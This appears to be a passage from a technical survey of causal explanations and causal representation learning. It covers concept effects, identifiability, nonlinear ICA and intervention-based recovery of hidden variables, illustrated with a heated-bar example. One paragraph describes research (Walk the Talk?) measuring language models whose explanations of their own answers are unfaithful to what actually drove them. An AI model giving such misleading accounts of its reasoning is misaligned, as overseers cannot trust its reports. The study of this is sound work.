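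In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to plan for the retraining by looking for a scoring rule that stays the same when it is retrained on applicants who have responded to it. In tests on simulated loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, such rules had lower error after people responded than rules fitted to the original data, and the gap grew as people responded more strongly. The proof of convergence covers only extremely weak responses, far weaker than those for which the method worked in practice. It also needs a causal graph that somebody has supplied.

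### When concepts occur together

People usually prefer explanations of an image's classification that refer to concepts, such as "car" or "night", rather than pixels. But these explanations can be wrong because concepts tend to occur together.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a set of street photographs in which bicycles and cars usually appear together. A classifier learns to recognise bicycles and does not rely on cars, so editing the cars out of a photograph hardly changes its output. But its output for "bicycle" is higher on photographs with cars, because those photographs have more bicycles. A method that uses only correlations will wrongly list "car" among the reasons for the classification.

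They define the causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is the image, E is an average over images, and "do" means we add or remove the concept and leave everything else alone. Without the "do", the formula would just compare images that happen to have the concept with images that don't.

Measuring a concept's effect requires pairs of images that differ only in that concept. Goyal and colleagues first drew such pairs. Each image showed one red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical, and networks learned to identify its orientation. The researchers could redraw the same bar in the other colour and measure exactly how much a network relied on colour.

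For ordinary photographs nobody can redraw the scene, so they trained a variational auto-encoder, a kind of auto-encoder that can also generate new images, and told it which concept each training image contained. They used it either to generate pairs of new images with and without the concept, or to encode a real image and decode it again with the concept switched. For comparison they used the plain difference in averages and TCAV, an earlier method based on correlations between concepts and a network's internal representations. On the coloured bars they got these results:

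| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Generated pairs | Switched real images | Difference in averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the network did not use colour at all, but both correlational methods gave colour some importance. TCAV measures a different quantity, so its size isn't directly comparable with the others. Estimates from generated pairs were close to the true effects throughout. Estimates from switching real images were much less accurate, and in the second row they detected almost none of a substantial effect.

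The generator can also pick up the confounding it is supposed to remove. If few of its training images show a bicycle without a car, it may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the label itself has a large effect and that a randomly assigned dummy concept has none. The estimates are probably wrong if the generator fails either check, and they may be wrong even if it passes both.

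With text, people can write the missing half of each pair. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, for which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one concept. Many popular explanation methods estimated the effects of these changes badly, often no better than simply comparing reviews with matching concepts. But the reviews were short and had only four concepts, and a person's rewrite only approximates what the review would have said if the concept had really been different.

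Toker and colleagues instead wrote a structural causal model for each of three tasks: detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. A language model turns the values of the concepts into text. To make a pair of texts, they change one concept, let the change affect the concepts downstream, keep all the noise terms fixed and have the language model write the text again. They then know exactly how the change affects the classifier, at least for this artificial text. Across five classifiers, the best explanation methods matched each text with similar ones, using representations from a model trained on the same data, but they left a lot of room for improvement. Some language models used as classifiers, such as GPT-4o, hardly changed their predictions when demographic concepts changed, possibly because of training meant to reduce bias.

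Goyal and colleagues measured a concept's effect with all other concepts held fixed, while Toker and colleagues' benchmark lets the other concepts respond. Suppose a CV-screening model looks only at work experience, and education affects experience. Changing a candidate's education has no effect on the model's output if we hold experience fixed, but it has an effect if experience can change too. Likewise, the loan applicant's salary counted for 1 point per unit with savings held fixed, and for 2.5 when savings could rise. An explanation that reports "the effect of education" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether experience was held fixed.

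The same approach can test the reasons that language models give for their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how much a model's answers change when one concept in a question changes and everything else stays fixed, then compares this with how often the model's explanations mention that concept. The explanations are unfaithful if they rarely mention a concept that has a large effect on the answers.

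### Is it enough for an explanation to be useful?

Karimi and colleagues partly accept the objection that an explanation only has to help with the task at hand. They think counterfactual explanations that ignore causation are still good for checking whether a model is fair or robust, and for predicting what it will do. To predict whether the bank will lend to the next applicant, we need its formula and the applicant's numbers, but we don't need to know where the savings came from.

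The refused applicant may not need a causal model from the bank either. If the bank gives her the formula and tells her she is 25 points short, she can work out the rest from what she knows about her own spending. Her estimate of how much of a raise she would save is probably better than a figure for the whole population.

Whether an explanation is useful also depends on the person receiving it. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, an applicant in the German credit data. She could save more, borrow less or repay sooner, but the house she hopes to buy may sell soon, so she would rather change the terms of the loan than build up savings. A single counterfactual explanation might leave out the options she cares about, while a list of every successful applicant would overwhelm her. The paper's method adjusts the explanation to her preferences.

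But Ruth wants to get a loan, and *Rational Shapley Values* accepts Karimi and colleagues' point that advice on how to get one requires causal information. An explanation that is wrong about the effects of an action isn't useful to someone who needs to act. I think this answers the objection for recourse, but not for tasks that involve only prediction under unchanged conditions.

The experiments on recourse don't show whether people given causal explanations predict a model's outputs better, make better decisions or rely on the model only when it is right. Karimi and colleagues calculated effort from a formula, and König and colleagues simulated applicants who did exactly as advised. Real applicants might misread the advice, or correct it using their own knowledge. To test whether causal explanations help, researchers would have to give them to some people and ordinary explanations to others,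 and include cases where the model is wrong.

### Variables that one can change one at a time

All of these methods start from a list of things that somebody could change separately, such as salary and savings, or the colour and orientation of a bar. Goyal and colleagues state this as an assumption and note that it fails for concepts that exclude each other. It can fail even for columns in a table, since, as Karimi and colleagues point out, finding a better-paid job changes a person's income and length of employment at once.

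The problem is much worse with raw inputs. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes a model that labels a picture of a red sports car "positive". A pixel attribution highlights the car, but it can't show whether the model responded to the car, its colour or its sportiness, because the same pixels carry all three. It therefore doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do with a red bus or a grey sports car.

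The heated bar provides a numerical example of this. Suppose a program correctly estimates the temperature by subtracting sensor 2's reading from sensor 1's. For readings of 8.5 and 6.5, it outputs 2. Both readings average 0, so Janzing and colleagues' method attributes +8.5 to sensor 1 and −6.5 to sensor 2. This describes the program correctly, because lowering only the second input raises the estimate.

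This attribution would mislead an operator who used it as a guide to the bar, because dimming the bar by one unit lowers both readings by one and leaves the estimate unchanged. If we describe the same program in terms of temperature and glow, it computes (T + G) − G, which is just T. The attribution is then 2 to temperature and 0 to glow, which is what the operator needs to know. The definition of attribution is the same in both cases. But to get from the sensor readings to the useful description, we must already know how the sensors mix temperature and glow.

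## Why can causal variables not be read off ordinary data?

We cannot tell from readings of an undisturbed bar how the two sensors mix temperature and glow, however many readings we take, because many different pairs of hidden variables, with different arrows between them, would produce exactly the same readings. The same problem affects any ordinary i.i.d. dataset.

A model is identifiable if different values of its unknown quantities always give different distributions of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, it prints heads 84% of the time. With μ = 5 and σ = 5 it does the same, because the probability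 of heads depends only on the ratio of μ to σ. More draws would improve the estimate of that ratio but could not determine μ or σ separately.

### Four models of the same bar

Take two independent normal variables, e₁ and e₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair of values is proportional to exp(−(e₁² + e₂²)/2), which depends only on the pair's distance from the origin. On a graph, many such pairs form a round cloud, and turning the cloud by any angle θ leaves it looking the same. The turned coordinates

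a = e₁ cos θ + e₂ sin θ
b = −e₁ sin θ + e₂ cos θ

are therefore also independent and normal with variance 1. Any mixture of e₁ and e₂ is also a mixture of a and b, in different proportions.

The polished bar shows what this means in practice. Its equations are T := U_T and G := 2T + U_G, sensor 1 reads T + G, and sensor 2 reads G. The readings have variances of 10 and 5 and a covariance of 7. Because they are normal with mean 0, these three numbers are all that unlimited data could reveal, and at least four models reproduce them:

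| Model | Hidden variables | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | T with variance 1; G := 2T + noise of variance 1 | T + G | G |
| No arrow | e₁ and e₂, independent, variance 1 | 3e₁ + e₂ | 2e₁ + e₂ |
| No arrow, turned | a and b, independent, variance 1 | 2.6a − 1.8b | 2a − b |
| Arrow reversed | G with variance 5; T := 0.4G + noise of variance 0.2 | T + G | G |

In the second row, for example, the variances are 3² + 1² = 10 and 2² + 1² = 5, and the covariance is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

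In that model, e₁ is the temperature and e₂ is the noise term for the bar's surface. The model has no variable for glow, and temperature affects each sensor directly. The third model rotates e₁ and e₂ by about 53°, so that a = 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ and b = −0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂, each a mixture of temperature and surface noise. If a bar has temperature 2 and surface noise 0.5, the readings are 6.5 and 4.5, and the third model's variables are a = 1.6 and b = −1.3. The last model has the right variables but reverses the causal direction, so that the glow heats the bar.

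The models predict different effects from the same action. If an operator uses the lamp to raise the glow by one unit, sensor 1's reading should rise by 1 under the true model and by 1.4 under the reversed one. The undisturbed readings include no such action.

### When the mixing is curved

Turning the cloud leaves it looking the same only because the variables are normal. If e₁ and e₂ were spread evenly over an interval, the cloud would be square, and a turned square looks different. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, uses this. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to normal than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the combinations of readings that are furthest from normal. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that when the mixing is linear, ICA recovers independent non-normal sources, but not their order or scale.

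This no longer works if the mixing can be curved, as it is when a camera turns a scene into pixels. The mathematician Georges Darmois showed why in 1952, with a construction that we can apply to the bar. Call sensor 1's reading the first "source". For the second, take all the occasions on which sensor 1 gave the same reading, and find where sensor 2's reading ranks among them:

z = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

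When sensor 1 reads 6.5, sensor 2 reads 4.55 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a sensor 2 reading of 4.5 is at about the 44th percentile for that sensor 1 reading. Whatever sensor 1 reads, this percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so it is independent of sensor 1. Sensor 2's reading can be worked out from sensor 1's reading and the percentile. The data could therefore be a nonlinear mixture of two independent sources, one of which is sensor 1 itself.

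We could just as well have started from sensor 2 or from any blend of the two sensors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, since any observed variable could count as an independent component. Assuming that the sources are not normally distributed doesn't help, because we can stretch the ranks to follow any distribution. With more than two readings, we rank each one among the cases that match on all the earlier ones. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) generalised the construction and showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

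### The 2018 impossibility theorem and experiment

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that neural networks cannot, in general, find the separate factors behind unlabeled images, although many researchers had hoped they would. If two or more independent factors have a probability density, infinitely many reversible transformations scramble them so that every new coordinate depends on every old one, yet leave their distribution unchanged.

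The proof uses the same rotation, but first converts factors that are not normally distributed into ones that are. Suppose two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one case has the values 0.5 and 0.9. Converting each value to the point at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution gives 0 and 1.28. Rotating this pair by 53° gives 1.03 and 0.77, and converting back to percentiles gives 0.85 and 0.78. Doing this to every case produces two new factors that are also independent and evenly spread, but each is a blend of the original two. A decoder that first reverses these steps would produce exactly the same images from the new factors, so a learner that has only the images cannot tell which pair is the original.

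Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that this would not surprise anyone who knew the work on ICA. They added a construction in which the factors are completely entangled. Their theorem covers only independent factors, though they expected a similar result for dependent ones.

They also tested whether existing methods worked in practice, despite the theorem. They trained models using six methods based on variational auto-encoders, each with a penalty meant to separate the factors. They tried each method at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images, which showed objects such as simple shapes and toy cars. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and other random choices in training, for a total of more than 12,000 models. Because they knew the true factors behind the images, they could score each model with six measures of disentanglement.

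On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with a bad setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

Some models separated the factors well, but there was no reliable way to find them without labels. Quantities computable without labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The researchers also used labels to choose the best settings, then reused those settings in new runs. With a new seed but the same images and measure, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 81% of the time. This fell to 59% on different images, and to 55% when the measure changed too. Higher scores did not reliably mean that a later classifier needed fewer examples. *A Sober Look at the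 Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version with over 14,000 models and eight sets of images, reached the same conclusions.

Locatello and colleagues urged researchers to state their assumptions and any supervision openly, and to show concrete benefits. They thought using interaction, weak labels or time-ordered data was more promising. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, start from the impossibility result and use pairs of images taken before and after an unknown intervention. Ren, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry*, trace the field's main guarantees to several sources of data, side information or interventions.

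### What a guarantee leaves open

Later guarantees usually say that the variables are identifiable up to some equivalence class, and four such classes are common. In the examples below, the true variables are temperature T and glow G, with room brightness added where a third is needed.

| Remaining ambiguity | What the learner might return | What a reader can safely conclude | What stays unknown |
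|---|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | −4G and 10T | Whether one difference in temperature is twice another | Which coordinate is temperature, and which direction is hotter |
| Element-wise nonlinear function | G³ and exp(T) | Whether two bars have the same temperature | How large a difference or an effect is |
| Blocks | Two blends of T and G in one block, and room brightness in another | Whether anything in a block has changed | Which variable in the block changed |
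| Affine function | T + G + 1 and G − 2 | That some weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, gives the temperature | What any single coordinate stands for |

If only the order and scale of the variables are unknown, a reader who knows which variable causes the other can still give the size of the effect in standard deviations. For the polished bar, raising the temperature by one standard deviation changes the glow by 2/√5, or about 0.89, of its standard deviation. The reader would need outside information to know whether the glow goes up or down.

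Element-wise ambiguity can reverse the meaning of a coordinate. Brehmer and colleagues give the example of a row of standing stones that can knock one another over. One model records whether each stone is standing, counting from the front, while another records whether each stone has fallen, counting from the back. The two models are equivalent, so a reader who assumes that 1 means "standing" may mistake fallen stones for standing ones and vice versa.

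Some guarantees allow the learned variable to be a function of the true one that cannot be reversed. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in the simplest models based on changing variances, only the square of each component can be recovered. Since T is a departure from the ordinary temperature, its square would show that a bar is unusually hot or cold, but not which.

Average effects cannot be estimated when a variable's scale is unknown and nonlinear, but Yao and colleagues point out that some other quantities still can be, such as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Background variables needed only for adjustment can stay mixed within a block, provided the block keeps all the information about them.

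An affine guarantee adds nothing for the bar, because the raw sensor readings are already an affine function of temperature and glow. It would be a major step for images, where removing the nonlinear part of the mixing would let a person with a few labelled examples find the temperature by ordinary linear regression. With two coordinates and no measurement error, three suitable examples are enough.

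### Finding the variables and finding the arrows

Better sensors might not settle the direction of the arrow between temperature and glow. Suppose we replace the bar's two sensors with six noisy ones whose errors are independent, and we know that three respond only to temperature and three only to glow. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) uses this kind of rule about which sensors measure which variable to determine the variances and covariances of the hidden variables. If all the variables are normally distributed and the relations are linear, the data determine the graph only up to *Markov equivalence*, meaning that they cannot distinguish graphs that imply the same conditional independences. An arrow in either direction between temperature and glow implies no independences, so the data cannot show which direction is correct.

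It is also possible to have the right arrow and the wrong variables. Go back to the original two sensors, and define a new variable H := cT + U_G, where c is any number. The readings are then

X₁ = (3 − c)T + H
X₂ = (2 − c)T + H

The terms in c cancel, so every value of c fits equally well. With c = 2, H is the glow. With c = 0, there is no arrow, and with c = −5, heating the bar lowers H. T → H is the correct graph for every c except 0, so knowing which way the arrow points would not be enough for the learner to identify H.

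This ambiguity remains when the noise is not normal. Ren and colleagues cite a result for linear models with non-normal noise, in which the data determine the product

K = F(I − A)⁻¹

up to the order and scale of its columns. Here A contains the causal coefficients, F describes how the variables feed the sensors, and I is the identity matrix. K describes how the noise terms reach the sensors, and for our bar its rows are (3, 1) and (2, 1). We can choose almost any A and then choose F to compensate. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) proves that, without limits on the mixing, every permissible set of causal coefficients fits.

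If we could measure temperature and glow directly, non-normal noise would be enough to find the direction of the causal arrow. ICA would give us the two noise terms, T and G − 2T, in an unknown order. The noise term for glow must involve glow, so it is G − 2T, and the arrow runs from temperature to glow. With unknown sensors, this argument fails because we don't know which combination of readings is the glow.

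There is an important exception to the general pessimism, which relies on curved causal mechanisms. Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, assume that the sensors mix the variables linearly, that each variable is a curved function of its causes, and that the noise is normal. Suppose the bar's glow is G := f(T) + U_G, with f curved, as it really is over a wide range. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability density of T and G is

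−T²/2 − (G − f(T))²/2

If we change only the glow, the second derivative of this expression is −1 everywhere. In any direction that also changes the temperature, the second derivative varies from place to place. A learner can look for the one direction in which it is constant, which for our sensors is the direction in which both readings rise equally. The difference between the readings does not change in that direction, and that difference is the temperature. If f were a straight line, the second derivative would be constant in every direction, so the learner could not use it to tell this direction from the others.

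Even here, the learner recovers glow only as a blend of glow and temperature. In general, Welch and colleagues can separate a variable from those downstream of it, but not from those upstream or at the same level. They prove that the noise terms of variables at the same level stay mixed, because these terms are normally distributed and can be rotated.

The method also needs accurate second derivatives, which are hard to estimate. In simulations with four variables in a chain, the recovered noise terms had an average correlation of almost 1 with the true ones when the researchers supplied exact derivatives. When they estimated the derivatives from samples, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.45, and it was no better with 50,000 samples than with 5,000.

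### Is a preference for simple models enough?

These rival models may be contrived, and a learner that prefers simple or sparse explanations might avoid them. Locatello and colleagues allow for this possibility. Their theorem shows that learning requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit.

Some assumptions restore identifiability. Hyvärinen and Pajunen show that if there are two variables, the mixing function preserves angles, and some other conditions hold, the solution is unique up to a rotation. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that independent sources are identifiable up to order and element-wise functions when the links from sources to observations are sparse in a suitable way. In the bar with six sensors, each sensor responds to only one variable, so a preference for few links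 would favor the correct variables.

With the original two sensors, the same preference points to a wrong one. The true model has four links: one from temperature to glow, two from glow to the sensors, and one from temperature to sensor 1. A model with two independent variables needs only three:

X₁ = 3.13a + 0.45b
X₂ = 2.24a

Here a is the glow on another scale, but b is proportional to T − 0.4G, which is how much hotter the bar is than we would predict from its glow. Another model with three links treats the two readings as the causal variables, with an arrow from one to the other. Both models fit perfectly and have fewer links than the true one.

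Another common preference is to keep whatever explains the most variance. A learner limited to one number from the two readings would keep roughly 0.82X₁ + 0.58X₂, which accounts for 99.6% of their total variance. This equals 0.82T + 1.39G, so it mixes the bar's temperature and glow instead of isolating either. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) give the same warning about linear models in general in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*.

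The 12,000 models are also evidence against relying on built-in preferences, since all six methods had one and the random seed still made a large difference. But the models were small networks trained on simple images, so they don't rule out that better preferences could work. On CausalVerse, a more recent benchmark, Li and colleagues found that how well a causal constraint works depends strongly on the training task.

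A preference for sparsity, such as the one in the sparse autoencoders that researchers apply to language models, is therefore useful if the world is sparse in the same way. In the bar example, we could check this by taking the sensors apart or by intervening. For linear models, *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) proves that data from the undisturbed system plus one perfect intervention on each hidden variable are enough to identify those variables.

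## How do interventions reveal causal variables?

An intervention on one variable changes only one causal equation, so a learner with readings from before and after the intervention can look for the combination of readings that the change affected. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires and colleagues use this idea in a proof for systems whose causal equations and mixing are both linear.

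### Two experiments on the bar

Take the polished bar again, with T := U_T, G := 2T + U_G, and readings X₁ = T + G and X₂ = G. When the noise is normal, the probability density of a pair of readings depends only on the sum of the squared noise terms, each divided by its variance. For the undisturbed bar this sum is

T² + (G − 2T)² = (X₁ − X₂)² + (3X₂ − 2X₁)² = 5X₁² − 14X₁X₂ + 10X₂²

The inverse covariance matrix holds the coefficients of the last expression. In this example it is [[5, −7], [−7, 10]], where each inner bracket is a row and the two −7s add up to the coefficient −14. Anyone with enough readings can calculate this matrix from the readings' variances and covariances, without knowing that temperature or glow exists.

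The sum has one square for each causal equation, so an intervention on one variable replaces one square. In general, let M be the matrix that turns readings back into causal variables, and let B be the matrix that turns causal variables into noise terms of variance 1. For the bar, the rows of B are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The inverse covariance is Θ = MᵀBᵀBM. If the intervention in environment k changes one row of B from b to b′ (both written as columns), then

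Θₖ − Θ₀ = Mᵀ(b′b′ᵀ − bbᵀ)M

The rank of such a difference is the smallest number of squared sums needed to write it, here at most two. If the variable has no causes, b and b′ each have one nonzero entry, in the same place, so a single square is enough and the rank is one.

Suppose an operator first makes the heater unsteady, which raises the variance of T from 1 to 4. In a second experiment, the operator returns the heater to normal, slides the sleeve over the bar, and lets the lamp's brightness vary around the ordinary glow with variance 1. G then no longer depends on T.

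| Environment | Sum of squares | Inverse covariance | Change from undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | T² + (G − 2T)² | [[5, −7], [−7, 10]] | none |
| Unsteady heater | T²/4 + (G − 2T)² | [[4.25, −6.25], [−6.25, 9.25]] | −0.75 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] |
| Sleeve and lamp | T² + G² | [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] | [[−4, 6], [6, −8]] |

The change caused by the unsteady heater has rank one, so the heater acted on a variable that has no causes. The entries of the matrix [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] are the coefficients of (X₁ − X₂)², so that variable is X₁ − X₂, the temperature.

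The lamp's change has rank two, so it acted on a variable that has a cause, which can only be temperature. Since the intervention was perfect, the inverse covariance in this environment must be a multiple of the temperature pattern plus the square of the second variable alone. Subtracting t times the temperature pattern leaves [[1 − t, t − 1], [t − 1, 2 − t]], which is a single square only if t = 1. The remainder is then [[0, 0], [0, 1]], or X₂², so the second variable is X₂, the glow. Regressing glow on temperature in the undisturbed data then gives the coefficient 2.

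These experiments rule out the rival models that fitted the undisturbed readings. If the glow heated the bar, making the heater unsteady would have changed both equations, raising the variance of G from 5 to 17 and its effect on T from 0.40 to 0.47. The model with two independent variables and no arrow is consistent with the heater experiment, but an intervention on one of its variables could never produce a change of rank two.

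With more variables, Squires and colleagues start with the environments whose changes have rank one. They set aside the directions found there and repeat the search in what is left, moving down the graph. The proof uses only variances and covariances, so the noise need not be normal. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the result to systems with more hidden variables than sensors. It uses statistics beyond the covariance, which carry extra information only when the noise is not normal.

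### When a camera replaces the sensors

If a camera replaces the two sensors, the mixing is nonlinear, so the inverse covariance of the pixels no longer has this simple pattern. But a learner can still compare the density of the same image in two environments. In each environment, this is the density of the underlying T and G, multiplied by a factor for how much the mixing function stretches or squeezes the space around them. The mixing function is the same in both environments, so the factor cancels when we divide one density by the other.

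For the unsteady heater, the logarithm of this ratio is 3T²/8 − ln 2. For the sleeve and lamp, it is ((G − 2T)² − G²)/2. Both formulas contain the same squares as before and hold for any camera that loses no information. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) uses these log ratios to prove that one perfect intervention per variable is enough when the causal equations are linear with normal noise. The shapes of the ratios determine the mixing function up to a linear map, and the argument of Squires and colleagues completes the proof. The theorem fails if the noise can have any distribution.

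Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the assumption of linear equations, and in return they ask for two different perfect interventions on each variable. Suppose the lamp's brightness varies around 4 in one experiment and around 5 in another, with variance 1 both times. The logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first is

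(G − 4)²/2 − (G − 5)²/2 = G − 4.5

Temperature cancels out completely, whatever its distribution and however the camera works. It would not cancel completely in a comparison with undisturbed data, because there the glow still depends on temperature. The learner must know which two datasets share a target, but need not know what the target is. With only two variables, undisturbed data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, provided that the old and new mechanisms do not happen to match in a contrived way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that, even with more interventions, the order of the variables and a reversible function applied to each would remain unknown. The strength of each causal arrow, measured in terms of information, is the same in every equivalent solution.

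Varıcı and colleagues work with the *score*, the gradient of the log density. When the score is written in terms of temperature and glow, making the heater unsteady changes it by (0.75T, 0), so only the temperature entry changes. When it is written in terms of the sensor readings, both entries change. The learner looks for an encoder that makes these differences as small as possible, as the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) introduced the approach, and *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) covers both linear and general mixing. According to a comparison by Ng, Xie and colleagues in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2025), the approach needs perfect interventions to recover everything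 under general mixing, but the learner doesn't need to know which datasets share a target.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) instead restricts the mixing function to polynomials. For example, if the sensor readings depend on a single hidden variable z through terms no higher than z², the learner has to reproduce them from its own coordinate and that coordinate's square. If the coordinate contained a z² term, its square would contain z⁴, which the readings do not contain, so the coordinate must be a straight-line function of z. With several variables, the same argument shows that each learned coordinate must be an affine mixture of them.

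Interventions that hold one variable constant then separate the mixtures. If the lamp fixes the glow at exactly 4 while the temperature varies, the only weighted sums of the two readings that stay constant are multiples of X₂. This works even if the held variable and its value are unknown. Ahuja and colleagues assume nothing about the distribution of the variables, and they allow loops in the causal graph. However, the method needs many sensors. Ten variables mixed by a general cubic polynomial require at least 286 observed numbers, which is few for an image but many for a laboratory bench.

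In all of these results, the "before" and "after" data may come from different bars. Brehmer and colleagues instead assume paired data, in which the same bar appears before and after an intervention and every noise term the intervention did not affect keeps its value. When the operator fits the sleeve and lamp, both readings of that bar move by the same amount, so X₁ − X₂ does not change. The learner can detect this in each pair, without comparing whole distributions. On simple images, including simulated robot manipulation, they reliably recovered the variables and the graph. But such pairs are hard to get. In biology, for example, measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so the same cell can't be measured both before and after an intervention.

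| Result | Causal equations | Mixing function | Data | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Undisturbed data and one perfect intervention per variable | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | Undisturbed data and one intervention per variable that holds it constant | Variables up to order, shift and scale |
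| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, normal noise | Any smooth, reversible function | Undisturbed data and one perfect intervention per variable that leaves it random | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any smooth, reversible function | Two different perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | Variables up to order and element-wise functions; graph |
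| *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, general case | Any | Any smooth, reversible function | Perfect interventions, pairing unknown | Variables up to order and element-wise functions; graph |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Any whose noise terms can be worked out from the variables | Any smooth, reversible function | Pairs from before and after unknown perfect interventions | Variables up to order and element-wise functions; graph |

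Each row also has smaller conditions, such as smooth densities. The rows can't be ranked on a single scale, because Ahuja and colleagues rely on interventions that hold a variable at one exact value, while Buchholz and colleagues have to exclude them. When the glow is fixed at 4, the data come from a thin slice of the possible states, so a general mixing function could be distorted elsewhere without changing the data.

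### Learning by telling environments apart

A well-trained classifier estimates these density ratios, which suggests a practical method. Suppose a classifier is given the readings 6.5 and 4.5, from a bar with T = 2 and G = 4.5, and must estimate whether they come from the unsteady heater or the undisturbed bar. The logarithm of the ratio is 3 × 4/8 − ln 2, or about 0.81, so the best estimate is a 69% chance of the unsteady heater. For the sleeve and lamp, the logarithm is −10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 against. A classifier that gives the right odds for every pair of readings has, in effect, learned how the odds depend on temperature and glow.

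Buchholz and colleagues build their contrastive algorithm on this:

1. Collect one undisturbed dataset and one dataset for each intervention. Give each intervention its own coordinate, since the order is arbitrary.
2. Pass every observation x through one neural network h, which returns as many numbers as there are causal variables. All the classifiers share this network.
3. For each intervention i, draw examples equally from its dataset and the undisturbed one, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Its estimate of the log odds must have the form

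   gᵢ(x) = αᵢ − βᵢhᵢ(x)² + γᵢhᵢ(x) + (wᵢ · h(x))²

4. Collect the weights wᵢ as the rows of a matrix W. Add one penalty to the classification loss if the off-diagonal entries of W form a loop, and another for their total size, which favours few arrows.
5. Adjust everything together until the loss stops falling. The outputs of h are the estimated variables, and the large off-diagonal entries of W are the estimated arrows.

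Step 3 restricts the classifier's form because an unrestricted classifier could predict just as well without representing glow separately. In the restricted form, the last term represents the old causal equation, and the terms with βᵢ and γᵢ represent the new distribution of the variable on its own. For the sleeve and lamp, the correct solution has (wᵢ · h)² = (G − 2T)²/2, so the ratio of the weight on T to the weight on G is −2, which gives the causal coefficient.

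In simulations with ten variables, about 20 arrows and 100 observed dimensions, the contrastive method reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.98. The MCC runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well single learned coordinates correlate with the true variables. The estimated graphs had 1.6 errors on average, counting a reversed arrow as two. An ordinary variational auto-encoder scored 0.62, and the linear method of Squires and colleagues scored 0.17, as expected with curved mixing. On computer-drawn images of five balls, whose positions were the causal variables, the contrastive method scored 0.94 and the auto-encoder 0.31.

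The theorem guarantees that the best solution is the right one, but training may not find it. If an intervention changes a variable's variance but not its mean, the odds depend on squared terms, so the heater classifier alone gives the same output for a bar that is 2 units hotter than usual and one that is 2 units colder. Buchholz and colleagues report that their algorithm often fails when interventions don't shift the mean. They repeated the simulations of Squires and colleagues, which had linear mixing and no such shifts. The version with a neural network had an MCC of 0.05, while a version restricted to linear encoders reached 0.90 on the same data, even though the variables were identifiable in both cases.

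### Weaker and fewer interventions

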